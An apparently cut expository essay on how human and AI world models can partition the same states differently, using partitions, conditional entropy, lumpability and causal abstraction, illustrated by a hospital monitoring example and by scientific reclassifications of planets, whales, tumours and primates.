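# When human and AI world models cut across each other

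## Two ways of dividing the same world

A world model is an agent's internal description of the world. It distinguishes some states from others and describes how those states change or respond to action. People have world models, and so do AI systems that predict what a camera or sensor will register next. Two such models can both describe the same world accurately but group its states differently. Often one grouping is only a more detailed version of the other, as a street map is of a road atlas. But sometimes each model draws distinctions the other ignores. The two models then cut across each other, and neither is a simplification of the other. Philosophers of science have long argued about this relation between classification systems. It matters for AI because people express what they want in their own categories, which may not match the ones an AI system uses.

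### World models and partitions

Researchers do not agree on what a world model is. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea to Kenneth Craik's 1943 proposal that organisms carry "working models" of their surroundings. It defines a world model as a compressed description, within limited computing power, of how the states of the physical world change. On this account, a good compression keeps the causal and physical structure and drops nuisance detail such as lighting, texture and sensor noise.

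*Medical world models* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) expresses the core idea as p(next state | present state, action), the probability of each next state given the present state and what someone does. In medicine the state is the patient's condition. Scans, blood tests and monitor traces measure it only partially, so the model has to infer it from them. The inferred state needs to contain only what prediction and control require, which depends on what the model has to predict. For example, a system that forecasts monitor readings needs different distinctions from a nurse who wants to know whether the patient is in pain.

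A partition divides a set of states into groups, called blocks, so that every state falls in exactly one. It shows which distinctions a model keeps, because the model does not tell apart states that share a block. Every variable defines a partition, with a block for each value. *Introduction to Logical Entropy and its Relationship to Shannon Entropy* (2021) gives an example with two dice, recording only whether each shows an odd or even number, so there are four possible outcomes. The parity of the first die sorts these outcomes into two pairs, and the parity of the second die sorts them into two different pairs.

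Each partition of a set of states also corresponds to one variable, as Garrabrant (2021) points out in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. Choosing variables therefore means choosing which states to distinguish. Garrabrant criticizes the usual methods of causal inference for starting from variables that somebody has already chosen. A doctor who misidentifies a symptom may then divide the case into the wrong variables and reason from them.

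### A patient and a monitor

Suppose a hospital patient is in one of six equally likely states. People sort the states by how well the patient is doing. An AI built to predict monitor readings sorts them by what the monitor registers, which here is movement and whether there is a pulse.

| State of the patient | People's category | The AI's category |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Awake and comfortable | comfortable | active |
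| 2. Asleep and comfortable | comfortable | still |
| 3. In pain but paralysed by a drug | suffering | still |
| 4. In pain and thrashing | suffering | agitated |
| 5. Recently dead | dead | no pulse |
| 6. Long dead | dead | no pulse |

The equal chances are unrealistic, but they keep the arithmetic short. The important pattern is in the two right-hand columns. The AI's model splits "comfortable" between "active" and "still", and "suffering" between "still" and "agitated", so "still" combines one state from each of these two human categories. Only "dead" matches one of the AI's categories exactly, under a different name.

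State 3 occurs, but rarely. Anaesthetists often give a paralysing drug alongside the anaesthetic, and the anaesthetic is occasionally too weak. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, cites a British national audit that found accidental awareness in about 1 in 8,000 operations with such drugs, against 1 in 136,000 without them. Paralysed patients who are aware try to move and cannot, and some have been aware while their brain monitors showed very low readings. In intensive care, *Guideline-Concordant Sedative and Analgesia Use in Critically Ill Patients* examined billing codes for 363,382 patient-days on which patients received both mechanical ventilation and a paralysing drug. It found no code for a sedative or a painkiller on 756 of those days, though gaps in billing could account for some of these.

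In *An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, Halder, Juel and colleagues (2026) come close to building the AI in the example. They analysed electrical recordings from the scalps of six healthy volunteers in three conditions: awake, awake but paralysed, and sedated and paralysed. They trained classifiers on different measures of the signal to tell the ordinary waking state from the sedated one, and several did so almost perfectly. But when tested on recordings of the volunteers awake but paralysed, most of the classifiers labelled them as sedated. The error rate ranged from 7% for alpha power, the strength of one brain rhythm, to 100% for Lempel–Ziv complexity, which measures how varied the signal is.

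Scalp recordings pick up electrical activity from muscles, and in the training data muscle activity and awareness were present together or absent together. A classifier therefore gained nothing in training by distinguishing them. The experiment had only six volunteers, the uncertainty range for alpha power's success rate runs from 44% to 97%, and the subject was awareness, not pain. Still, it provides a real case of a predictor that does well on its training task but puts a conscious, motionless person in the same category as an unconscious one.

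### How two partitions can relate

We can write the six states in a row, with a slash marking each boundary between categories. People group them as 12 / 34 / 56, with boundaries after 2 and 4. The AI groups them as 1 / 23 / 4 / 56, with boundaries after 1, 3 and 4.

Two such rows can be related in four ways. If all their walls stand in the same places, the partitions are identical. If the AI's row had all of people's walls and some extra ones, as 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 56 does, its partition would be finer, or a refinement of people's. If the AI's row had some of people's walls and no others, as 1234 / 56 does, its partition would be coarser, or a coarsening of people's. If each row has a wall that the other lacks, the partitions are cross-cutting. The patient example is cross-cutting because people's wall between 2 and 3 is missing from the AI's row, and the AI's walls after 1 and after 3 are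 missing from people's.

The row works as a picture because both groupings happen to keep neighbours together, but the exact definition needs no order among the states. One partition refines another if each of its blocks lies inside a single block of the other. Garrabrant describes a finer partition as a greater ability to distinguish. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same comparison to the simplified states that a learning agent uses, and notes that "coarser" gives only a partial order, which means some pairs cannot be ranked. Having more categories does not by itself make a model finer. The AI in the example has four categories and people have three, but the AI's model is not finer than theirs.

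The term "crosscut" comes from philosophy. Khalidi (1998), in *Natural Kinds and Crosscutting Categories*, gives the example of "parasite" and "insect": a flea is both, a tapeworm is only a parasite, and a fly is only an insect. Khalidi prefers "crosscut" to "overlap" because a category also overlaps any category it wholly contains, and containment causes no trouble.

Khalidi's term applies to single categories, but whole partitions can cut across each other in a milder way. An AI that distinguished waking comfort from sleeping comfort but grouped the suffering with the dead would have the row 1 / 2 / 3456. Neither this partition nor people's refines the other, because the AI divides some patients more finely than people do and others more coarsely. Yet no AI category crosses a human one in Khalidi's sense. In the patient example, "still" and "suffering" do cross, so that example is the harder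 kind.

A partition of the six states picked at random has about a 94% chance of cutting across people's partition. There are 203 ways to partition six states. Eight of them equal or refine people's partition, since each of its three pairs can stay whole or split, and five equal or coarsen it. People's own partition appears in both counts, so 12 of the 203 line up with it and the other 191 cut across it.

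Learned models are not random picks, though. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, argue that minds facing the same environment largely converge on similar concepts. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which suggests that they have already singled out most of the things a word could plausibly mean. Researchers find what appear to be human concepts inside neural networks, and the internal representations of separate networks resemble one another. The count of 191 only shows that agreement between two models needs an explanation. Wentworth and Lorell's evidence suggests that there often is one, but agreement could still fail for particular categories, possibly including "suffering".

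### Measuring uncertainty and describing causes

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable X with probabilities p(x), it is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), which gives 1 bit for a fair coin and about 1.58 bits for people's three equally likely categories. Conditional entropy, H(Y | X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y | x), is the average uncertainty that remains about Y once X is known. *What can (partition) logic contribute to information theory?* (2016) describes it as the information in one variable that the other does not contain.

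In the hospital, learning that the AI's category is "active", "agitated" or "no pulse" settles the human category. Learning that it is "still", which happens a third of the time, leaves "comfortable" and "suffering" equally likely, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average is one third of a bit. In the other direction, "comfortable" and "suffering" each leave 1 bit of uncertainty about the AI's category and "dead" leaves none, for an average of two thirds of a bit. Provided every state has some probability, an average of zero means that the known variable determines the other, so its partition refines the other's. If both averages are above zero, the partitions cut across each other. Wentworth and Lorell take a small value to mean that one variable is "approximately" a function of the other.

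A partition contains no information about causes. The usual tool for representing them is the structural causal model, which consists of variables and equations. Factors outside the model set the values of some variables, and the equations give each of the others as a function of its causes. An intervention forces a variable to a chosen value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) describes this as surgery on a diagram, which replaces the variable's equation with a constant and cuts the arrows from its causes.

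Suppose one equation describes a living patient: the patient thrashes if there is pain and no paralysing drug. Half of the four living states involve pain. A nurse who sees that a patient is not thrashing can rule out state 4, and the chance of pain drops to one in three. A nurse who straps patients down without looking first also stops the thrashing, but the chance of pain among those patients is still one half. Interventions can also separate states that look alike. If the drug is withdrawn, the patient in state 3 begins to thrash while the patient in state 2 stays asleep. That difference is needed to predict what happens when someone withdraws the drug, but not to forecast passive readings.

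### Why a finer model would be easier

Much of the work on relating causal models deals with the nested case, where one model is a coarser description of the other. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) describes abstraction as a relation between fine-grained and coarse-grained variables for the same situation. Its simple example merges several versions of a treatment into one value, "treated", which is harmless as long as all the versions lead to the same outcomes. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives a practical reason for abstraction, which is that in many situations the existing causal model is too complicated for people to understand.

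Suppose the AI's model were finer in this way, with the row 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 56. *Lowerbounds for Bisimulation by Partition Refinement* (Groote, Martens and de Vink, 2023), a paper on algorithms that repeatedly split blocks of states, notes that every block of the coarser partition is a union of blocks of the finer one. "Suffering" would then be the AI's third and fourth categories combined, and an instruction to keep patients from suffering would translate exactly into an instruction to keep them out of those two categories. A correct list of categories would exist, though finding it could still be very hard if the AI had millions of them, all unlabeled.

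No correct list exists for the AI in the example, because none of the sixteen combinations of its four categories (counting the empty one) picks out exactly states 3 and 4. "Agitated" alone leaves out the paralysed patient. Adding "still" includes that patient, but also everyone who is peacefully asleep. A hospital that treated only "agitated" patients would leave the paralysed patient's pain untreated, and if it treated "still" patients as well, it would give painkillers to people who were just sleeping.

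Training the AI to forecast the same readings more accurately would not help, because states 2 and 3 produce the same readings. The missing distinction has to come from people's own model or from a more detailed description of the patient that underlies both models. If the AI's model were merely coarser than people's, it would also lack the distinction, but people could restate all of its categories in their own terms. They cannot do that here, because knowing that a patient is "comfortable" does not tell them whether the patient is "active" or "still".

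One question that follows is how to combine models that cut across each other. We can keep only the distinctions that each model can make by itself, keep every distinction that either makes, or work from the underlying system that both describe. Each option has drawbacks. A second question is what happens to the things people value when an AI's model replaces their own. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) poses a version of this question for a single agent that replaces its own model. If the agent's goal refers to states of the old model, the goal may have no clear meaning in the new one.

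De Blanc's test case is an agent that believes a corridor has four places, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then discovers that it has five. A computer search for the best map between the two models matched end with end, so the agent's goal was still to stand at the right-hand end. Under the same map, a goal of standing in the third of the four places would have become less precise, giving full value to the fourth of the five places and about half to the middle one.

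## Scientific reclassifications that split and merged categories at once

De Blanc's agent had a single goal to carry over when it replaced its model of the corridor. Scientists who replace a classification have much more to carry over, because laws, treatments and records already use the old categories. The new classifications of planets, whales, human tumours and primates each split some old groups and also combined things from different ones. These cases are well documented partly because they caused trouble, so they are poor evidence of how often reclassification both splits and merges categories. They are better evidence of what people then did with the old laws, treatments and records.

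### Planets before and after Copernicus

Astronomers in the tradition of Ptolemy, who worked in the second century, used "planet" for a body that wanders relative to the fixed stars. They counted seven: the Moon, Mercury, Venus, the Sun, Mars, Jupiter and Saturn. They did not count the Earth, since it was the place from which people watched the planets.

In *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543), Nicolaus Copernicus placed the Sun near the centre and made the Earth one of the planets that circle it. The Moon still circled the Earth, so it no longer belonged in the same category as Mars, but the terminology changed slowly. When Galileo discovered moons of Jupiter in 1610, he called them planets. Johannes Kepler called them satellites in 1611, but astronomers still used the term "secondary planets" in the eighteenth century.

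Reclassifying the Sun as a star took longer. Giordano Bruno argued in 1584 that the stars are suns, and René Descartes counted the Sun among the fixed stars in 1644. Good evidence came only in the nineteenth century. Friedrich Bessel measured the distance to a star in 1838, which let astronomers calculate how much light a star actually gives off. In 1864, William Huggins and William Miller identified familiar chemical elements in starlight.

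| Body | Before 1543 | Copernicus, 1543 | With the Sun as a star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | Earth | planet | planet |
| Mercury, Venus, Mars, Jupiter, Saturn | planet | planet | planet |
| Moon | planet | moon | moon |
| Sun | planet | Sun | star |
| Sirius and the other fixed stars | fixed star | fixed star | star |

Copernicus's scheme cuts across the old one. It splits the old planets into the Sun, the Moon and the other five, and it groups those five with the Earth. Both schemes still separate the fixed stars from everything else.

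That division disappears in the last column. Call two bodies linked if at least one of the two schemes puts them in the same category. The Earth is linked to Mars because both are planets in the new scheme. Mars is linked to the Sun and the Moon because all three were planets in the old scheme, and the Sun is linked to Sirius because both are now stars. Any division expressible in both schemes must keep linked bodies together, and chains of links connect all the bodies. The common coarsening, the finest partition that both schemes refine, is therefore a single block containing everything.

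This result is slightly odd, because both schemes separate the Earth from Sirius. The difficulty is where to draw the line. A line around the old planets and the Earth splits the new category "star", because it includes the Sun but not Sirius, while a line around the new planets splits the old category "planet".

Astronomers gave up the principle that every planet circles the Earth, and the laws that replaced it apply only to the new class of planets. Under Kepler's third law, published in 1619, the square of the time a planet takes to go round the Sun is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. Mars is 1.524 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is and takes 1.881 years to go round it, and both 1.524³ and 1.881² come to 3.54. Applying the same formula to the Moon's month and its distance from the Earth gives an answer that is wrong by a factor of about 330,000, because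 the Moon circles a much lighter body. The formula can't be applied to the Sun at all, because the Sun is the body the planets circle. The seven old planets included both the Sun and the Moon, so nobody could have found this law by looking for a regularity among them.

The observations remained usable because they recorded single bodies and did not depend on the category. Kepler worked out the orbit of Mars from positions recorded by Tycho Brahe, who believed that the Sun circles a motionless Earth. They agreed on which point of light was Mars even though they disagreed about what kind of body it was. Astrologers kept the old category, and the seven days of the week are still named after its members. The philosopher Thomas Kuhn later used the case to argue that some theories cannot be fully translated into one another.

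### Whale oil in a New York court

Carl Linnaeus, the Swedish naturalist whose naming system biologists still use, at first classed whales as fish. In the 1758 edition of his *Systema Naturae*, he moved them to the mammals. In the slash notation used for the hospital patients, with a cow and a herring as examples of the two classes, the old scheme is cow / whale herring and the new one is cow whale / herring.

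Only one kind of animal has moved, yet the two schemes already cut across each other. This happens whenever something moves between two categories that both have other members, because the new scheme separates it from things the old scheme grouped it with and groups it with things the old scheme separated it from. An ordinary correction can therefore produce cross-cutting categories without a scientific revolution.

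Sixty years after Linnaeus's change, a New York court had to decide whether a law used the old classification or the new one, as the Historical Society of the New York Courts recounts in *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*. To protect the public from contaminated oil, New York required sellers to have all fish oil gauged, inspected and branded, with a penalty of $25 for each uninspected barrel. Samuel Judd bought three barrels of whale oil that had not been inspected. James Maurice, an inspector, sued for the penalty, and Judd answered that whale oil was not fish oil.

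Maurice's lawyers presented evidence that people commonly understood "fish oil" to include whale oil, and cited scripture. The defence called Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history and former senator, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man". The jury found for Maurice after fifteen minutes.

The jurors had to decide what the legislature had meant by "fish", not what a whale is, so their verdict was not a defeat for science. The legislature had quite plausibly used the word as oil merchants did. The purpose of the law did not favour Mitchill's boundary either, since oil can be contaminated whether or not the animal it came from breathed air.

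Judd asked for a new trial. The legislature was considering a new bill by then, and the judge waited for it. The new law limited inspection to fish liver oil. The judge took this as confirmation that the old law had covered whale oil, and he refused the request. Maurice resigned because the post was no longer worth much to him.

The new wording was a good fix. Whalers boiled their oil out of blubber, so a law about liver oil excluded the whale oil actually on sale, however the reader classified whales. But the legislature found this wording only after a dispute had exposed the ambiguity, and a court could settle the case in the meantime. An AI system given an instruction in human categories may have to make the jurors' choice itself, which requires first noticing that the instruction is ambiguous.

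### Tumours sorted by their molecules

Doctors have traditionally classified cancers by the organ where they start and by how the cells look under a microscope. The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large American research programme, collected molecular measurements on thousands of tumours, so researchers could check whether grouping tumours by these measurements would produce the same categories.

Hoadley, Yau and colleagues (2014), in *Multiplatform Analysis of 12 Cancer Types Reveals Molecular Classification*, analysed 3,527 tumours of 12 types. They first grouped the tumours separately by each of five kinds of data, including gene activity, protein levels and extra or missing stretches of DNA. A second round of clustering then put together tumours that had repeatedly landed in the same groups. It produced 13 groups, 11 of them with more than ten tumours. Five of these corresponded almost exactly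 to a single traditional type, such as ovarian cancer or acute myeloid leukaemia. Others did not:

| Traditional type | Tumours | Where the molecular grouping put them |
|---|---|---|
| Head and neck | 304 | 301 in a "squamous-like" group |
| Lung, squamous | 238 | 206 squamous-like, 28 with the lung adenocarcinomas |
| Bladder | 120 | 74 in a bladder group, 31 squamous-like, 10 with the lung adenocarcinomas, 5 elsewhere |
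| Breast, basal-like | 139 | 131 in a group of their own |
| Breast, luminal | 597 | 594 in a second breast group |

The molecular scheme split bladder cancer and breast cancer. Knowing that a tumour came from the bladder leaves about 1.5 bits of uncertainty about its molecular group, and basal-like breast cancers were as different from luminal breast cancers as from lung cancers. The scheme also merged most head and neck cancers with most squamous lung cancers and a quarter of the bladder cancers, and it merged colon cancer with rectal cancer.

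About one tumour in ten changed class. Some of these changes corrected old mistakes. Pathologists re-examined the 28 squamous lung tumours that had been grouped with the adenocarcinomas, found no squamous features in 11, and relabelled those 11. The new classes also gave information about survival that the old ones lacked. Bladder cancer patients in the squamous-like group died sooner than those in the bladder group. Across the types that had split or merged, adding the molecular group to a statistical model improved its predictions of survival even when the model already included the tissue, the patient's age and the tumour's size and spread.

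Four years later, Hoadley, Yau and colleagues (2018) repeated the exercise in *Cell-of-Origin Patterns Dominate the Molecular Classification of 10,000 Tumors*, using 9,759 tumours of 33 types and a different clustering method, and found 28 groups. For 16 of the types, more than 80% of the tumours fell into one group. Six others, including bladder and stomach cancer, were so scattered that no group held half of any one type's tumours. Melanomas of the skin and eye merged, as did two of the three kinds of kidney cancer, while the third joined a cancer of the adrenal gland.

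The new categories also changed between 2014 and 2018. Head and neck cancers, almost entirely in one group in 2014, were among the six scattered types in 2018, and squamous cancers now occupied three main groups. The larger sample and the new method could each account for part of this. Clustering on one kind of measurement at a time gave between 10 and 25 groups, depending on the measurement. The most mixed of the 28 final groups held tumours of 25 types, which resembled each other largely in the immune cells and supporting tissue around the cancer, not in the cancer cells themselves.

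This case is the closest of the four to a trained AI system, because an algorithm drew the new boundaries without using the old labels. Most of the old categories reappeared, as Wentworth and Lorell's argument about convergence would suggest. The exceptions were concentrated in particular categories, so a figure of 90% agreement overall would have given a bladder cancer patient little reassurance. The analogy is limited because researchers chose what to measure, and the algorithm grouped tumours that were similar on those measurements. An AI trained to predict something or to earn a reward draws boundaries on a different basis, so its categories could agree with human ones more or less often than these did.

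### What happened to cancer treatment

For the most part, doctors kept the old classification and subdivided it. In *Classification of non-TCGA cancer samples to TCGA molecular subtypes*, Ellrott, Wong and colleagues (2025) built tools, trained on 8,791 tumours, that assign a new patient's tumour to one of 106 molecular subtypes. For most cancers, about ten molecular measurements gave nearly the best results. They arranged the subtypes within 26 groups of cancers defined mainly by tissue, because care generally starts from a known cancer type. This scheme keeps the splits that the molecular data suggested but drops the mergers, except for a few groups of closely related cancers. They describe the clinical use of molecular subtypes as still in its infancy for most cancers.

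Some treatments do cross the old boundaries, but eligibility for them depends on single molecular features rather than on the groups found by clustering. In 2017 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the immunotherapy drug pembrolizumab for any solid tumour with a certain defect in DNA repair. This was its first approval of a cancer drug regardless of where in the body the tumour began. In 2018 it approved larotrectinib for tumours in which a gene called NTRK has fused with another gene. According to *Evaluating Tissue-Agnostic Approvals in Thoracic and Head and Neck Malignancies* (2026), tumours shrank substantially or disappeared in 75% of the larotrectinib patients, who had 17 types of cancer between them.

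Such approvals are still rare. *An analysis of FDA drug approvals for oncological hematological malignancies* (2025) counts nine among 217 new drugs since 1998, or 4%. The official tests for deciding which patients qualify came an average of 707 days after the drugs, so for about two years the approvals relied on the new categories without an approved test for sorting patients into them.

Tissue has also turned out to matter within the new categories. The FDA (2022) approved the drugs dabrafenib and trametinib together for solid tumours with a mutation called BRAF V600E, but excluded colorectal cancer, which is known to resist such drugs. Myat, Thein and colleagues (2026) review the likely reason in *Understanding the Promise and Challenges of Tumor-Agnostic Therapy*. The mutation keeps a growth signal switched on, and the drugs block that signal. Colorectal cancer cells have a lot of a protein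 called EGFR, which can switch the signal back on. In one trial, only 12% of 43 colorectal patients responded to the two drugs. In biopsies, a marker of the growth signal had fallen by a median of 37%, compared with 75% in melanoma patients who had taken dabrafenib alone.

Even where the approval applies, Myat and colleagues report that the median response lasted from 1.8 months in bile duct cancers to 30 months in another type, though some of these figures come from very few patients. The systematic review *BRAF-targeted therapy in non-melanomatous BRAF-mutant tumours* (2026) likewise finds that the drugs work broadly but that their effect depends on the tissue. To use them, a doctor has to know both the mutation and the organ. Neither classification has replaced the other, and the prescribing rule combines the two.

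### Two lists of primates

The tumour studies compared whole classifications by counting how many tumours moved. Biologists have a more exact method, which compares categories two at a time. *Two Influential Primate Classifications Logically Aligned* (Franz, Pier and colleagues, 2016) applied it to the primate chapters in the 1993 and 2005 editions of *Mammal Species of the World*, a standard reference work. Colin Groves wrote both chapters, but he changed his classification considerably between them. The first has 317 categories, from single species up to the whole order of primates, and the second has 483.

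Take a category A from 2005 and a category B from 1993, each with at least one member. Exactly one of five relations holds between them:

| Relation | Meaning | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congruent | A and B have the same members | Hominidae (great apes and humans) in both editions | 283 |
| Includes | A contains all of B and more | Primates in 2005, Primates in 1993 | 2,053 |
| Included in | B contains all of A and more | *Microcebus murinus*, a mouse lemur, in 2005 and in 1993 | 1,649 |
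| Overlapping | A and B share members, and each has some that the other lacks | Cebidae, a family of monkeys, in both editions | 49 |
| Disjoint | A and B share no members | Hominidae in 2005, Cebidae in 1993 | 149,077 |

There are 317 × 483 = 153,111 pairs. Franz and colleagues entered only 402 of the relations by hand, most of them between species, and a computer program deduced the rest. For example, if one category lies inside a second, and the second is disjoint from a third, the first is also disjoint from the third. The deductions also relied on the assumptions that categories with the same parent never overlap and that a parent contains nothing beyond its children. *A scalable exemplar-based method for aligning biological taxonomies* (2026) uses the same five relations in a newer method for comparing mammal lists.

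The family Cebidae was split and merged with another family in the same reclassification. In 1993 it included most of the monkeys of Central and South America, among them capuchins, howler monkeys and night monkeys. In 2005 Groves moved the howlers, night monkeys and others to separate families, and added the marmosets and tamarins, which had previously had their own family.

The count of 49 overlapping pairs understates how much the two editions cut across each other. Most pairs, such as gorillas and lemurs, would be disjoint in any case, and the count leaves out a milder kind of cross-cutting in which no two categories overlap. For instance, Groves split the mouse lemur *Microcebus murinus* into three species and replaced four species of night monkey with two. The 2005 list is finer for lemurs and coarser for night monkeys, so neither list refines the other at the species level.

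Whether records can be translated between two schemes depends on how their categories relate. A museum specimen labelled *Microcebus murinus* under the 2005 scheme can safely keep that name under the 1993 scheme, because the later category lies inside the earlier one. But a specimen given that name under the 1993 scheme might belong to any of the three newer species, so somebody has to look at it again or use other information, such as where it was caught. Records can be translated both ways if the categories are congruent or disjoint, and only overlap prevents translation in both directions. For overlapping categories, Franz and colleagues suggest dividing the two into three parts, one for what they share and one for what belongs to each alone.

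Names are a poor guide to which animals are meant. In 203 cases the two editions use the same name for the same group of animals. In 97 they use one name for different groups or different names for one group. In 2015, Franz and colleagues searched an international database of specimens for *Microcebus murinus* and found about 540 records, the oldest from 1883. A user cannot tell from the name alone which version of the species the person who labelled a specimen had in mind.

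The counts also depend on how one defines a category. Twenty-four of the species in the 2005 list came from specimens that nobody had examined in time for the 1993 edition. Franz and colleagues treated a category as the set of its known members, so these species fell outside the 1993 category "Primates". At least 16 of the 49 overlaps exist only for this reason. The team acknowledges that this is a little unnatural, since Groves would surely have called the new lemurs primates if he had seen them in 1993. If anatomical features define the category instead, "Primates" is the same in both editions.

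Researchers comparing a human category with an AI's also have to decide whether to compare the categories' members or their rules. The two categories could have the same members in a set of test cases but follow different rules. They would then differ on the first case of a new kind, as happened when Halder and colleagues tested their classifiers on paralysed volunteers. Comparing known members would have missed that difference, but comparing rules requires knowing the AI's rule.

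Franz and colleagues had detailed documentation to work from. Each edition lists its species by name, with their older names and often comments on disputed boundaries, and the later edition refers back to the earlier one. The researchers still needed expert judgement to enter the 402 relations, and they warn that another expert might enter different ones. An AI system's internal categories come with no such documentation, so anyone studying them has to identify them before comparing them with human ones.

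## Relating two models through the system they both describe

Franz and colleagues could compare two lists of primates because both lists classified the same animals. To compare people's world model with an AI's, we also need something that both models classify. We use a shared system, L, which describes the same situation in more detail. One abstraction map takes each state of L to the state that describes it in people's model, and another does the same for the AI's model. In the hospital example, L consists of the six numbered patient states. People's map takes state 3 to "suffering", and the AI's map takes it to "still".

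In *Levels*, List (2019) gives each science its own set of possible states and relates the sciences through functions between these sets. One function maps every physical state to a corresponding biological state, and another maps it to a geological state. The physical facts therefore determine both the biological and the geological facts, but the biological facts don't determine the geological facts, or vice versa. List also requires each function to reach every state of the simpler model, so no model has a category that nothing could fall into.

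### The compatibility table

A state of people's model and a state of the AI's model are compatible if some state of L maps to both. For the hospital patients, each cell below lists the states of L that do so:

| | active | still | agitated | no pulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **comfortable** | 1 | 2 | | |
| **suffering** | | 3 | 4 | |
| **dead** | | | | 5, 6 |

The row for "comfortable" and the column for "still" each have two filled cells. Two models cut across each other exactly when at least one row and at least one column have more than one filled cell. If every column had just one filled cell, the AI's model would refine people's, and people's would refine the AI's if every row did.

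The two maps contain slightly more information than a list of compatible pairs, because several states of L can share a cell, as 5 and 6 do. *A classification of bisimilarities for general Markov decision processes* (2024) therefore treats a third object with two maps as a generalization of a relation between two sets.

The test also works for tables too large to write out. *Abstracting Causal Models* has an example with a grid of 100 × 100 pixels, each black or white. One model of this grid could record only how many pixels are black in the upper half, and another only how many are black in the left half. The halves overlap in 2,500 pixels, so two counts are compatible whenever they differ by 2,500 or less. Each count can run from 0 to 5,000, and every row and column of the table has at least 2,501 filled cells. The models therefore cut across each other thoroughly, although knowing one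 count usually still rules out some values of the other.

### When a grouping works as a model

So far the maps only label states. A world model also has to predict what happens next, so the present category must contain enough information to do that. The exact version of this requirement is called lumpability. A partition is lumpable for an action if, for any blocks B and C, every state in B has the same total probability of moving into C under that action. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to work by John Kemeny and Laurie Snell in 1960.

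*Perspectives on Multi-Level Dynamics* (2016) uses Kemeny and Snell's imaginary weather in the Land of Oz to show when a model's states can be merged. Sun follows rain and snow equally often, a quarter of the time, so we can merge them into "bad weather" and still forecast sun as well as before. If we instead merge rain and sun into "no snow", we forecast snow less well, because snow follows sun half the time but follows rain only a quarter of the time.

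An agent needs the condition to hold for each action it can take. Pachl and Sánchez Terraf (2017), in *Semipullbacks of labelled Markov processes*, picture a black box with one button per action, and their definition has a separate requirement for every button. A grouping can pass for one button and fail for another. Suppose hospital staff have three options, with certain outcomes to keep things simple:

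| Action | Effect in L | People's grouping | The AI's grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5 becomes 6; nothing else changes | lumpable | lumpable |
| Stop the paralysing drug | 3 becomes 4 | lumpable | fails: a "still" patient stays still from 2 but becomes agitated from 3 |
| Switch on a pump that sedates and relieves anyone who thrashes | 4 becomes 2 | fails: a "suffering" patient becomes comfortable from 4 but not from 3 | lumpable |

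Neither grouping is a complete working model of this ward. People's categories are not enough to predict what the pump will do, because it responds to movement.

The AI's failure when the drug stops would look like randomness in its model. In L, the result is certain for every patient, but in the AI's model, half of the "still" patients start to thrash and half do not, and the model cannot represent why. *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels* (2014) describes this as a failure of two levels to "mesh", because the detailed system is deterministic but the simplified one is not.

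A grouping can pass the test without being useful. A single block containing all six states is lumpable for every action, and so is a division of patients into the living and the dead, since none of the three actions kills or revives anyone. A grouping that fails can sometimes be fixed by adding a record of the past. *Software in the natural world* (2024) groups past histories that lead to the same predictions, which gives the coarsest grouping of histories that loses no predictive power. The present block of this grouping is always enough to predict the next. A record of a patient thrashing just before receiving the drug would help to separate state 3 from state 2, but a record that began after the patient was paralysed would not.

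### Intervening and simplifying in either order

Lumpability deals with the probabilities of the next state. For structural causal models, the corresponding requirement is that intervening and then simplifying gives the same result as simplifying and then intervening. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern make this precise. Let τ be the abstraction map from a detailed model M to a simple model N. Write u for the background factors and i for an intervention, so that M(u, i) is the state that results. N is an abstraction of M if, for every u and every allowed i,

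τ(M(u, i)) = N(u′, i′),

where u′ and i′ are the simple model's versions of u and i. The map τ has to reach every state of N, the map from u to u′ has to reach every background of N, and the interventions allowed in N have to be exactly the translations of those allowed in M.

τ determines the translation i′. To find it, we take all the detailed states in which the intervened variables have their forced values, and simplify each one with τ. If the result is exactly the set of simple states in which certain simple variables have certain values, then i′ forces those variables to those values. If the result is every simple state, i′ does nothing. In other cases, there may be no translation.

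In the earlier causal model, a living patient thrashes if there is pain and no paralysing drug. A simpler model might record only whether the patient thrashes. Removing the drug in the detailed model then translates as "do nothing" in the simple one, because some detailed states without the drug have thrashing and some do not. If a paralysed patient is in pain, removing the drug in the detailed model and then simplifying gives "thrashing", but simplifying first and then doing nothing gives "not thrashing". The results differ, so the simple model is not an abstraction of the detailed one once removing the drug is allowed.

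A simple model that includes only pain passes the test. "Remove the drug" again translates as "do nothing", but this time the translation is correct because removing the drug doesn't change the pain.

Beckers and Halpern give a similar example from physics. The detailed model has an object's velocity, height and mass, and the simple one has its kinetic and potential energy. Changing only the mass leaves any pair of energies possible, so it translates as "do nothing" in the simple model, but it usually changes both energies. They restore the abstraction by allowing only interventions that set all three detailed variables together. Whether one model is an abstraction of another therefore depends on which interventions are allowed. A model of a hospital ward could stop being an abstraction of a more detailed one if somebody gained a new way of intervening, even if its equations stayed the same.

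The pixel counts raise a further problem for cross-cutting models. If one model contains both counts, setting the upper count to 4,000 restricts the left count to at least 1,500. Someone who acts on a variable in one model therefore also restricts a variable in the other, perhaps one they have no word for.

Lorenz and Tull (2026) show in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* that many other definitions of causal abstraction are versions of a single equation of this form. De Blanc's early proposal has the same form but leaves out L. De Blanc wanted an agent to be able to predict an action's result in its new model by translating the state into the old model, predicting there and translating back. Such equations rarely hold exactly, and how to measure the error is a separate question.

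### Where the shared system could come from

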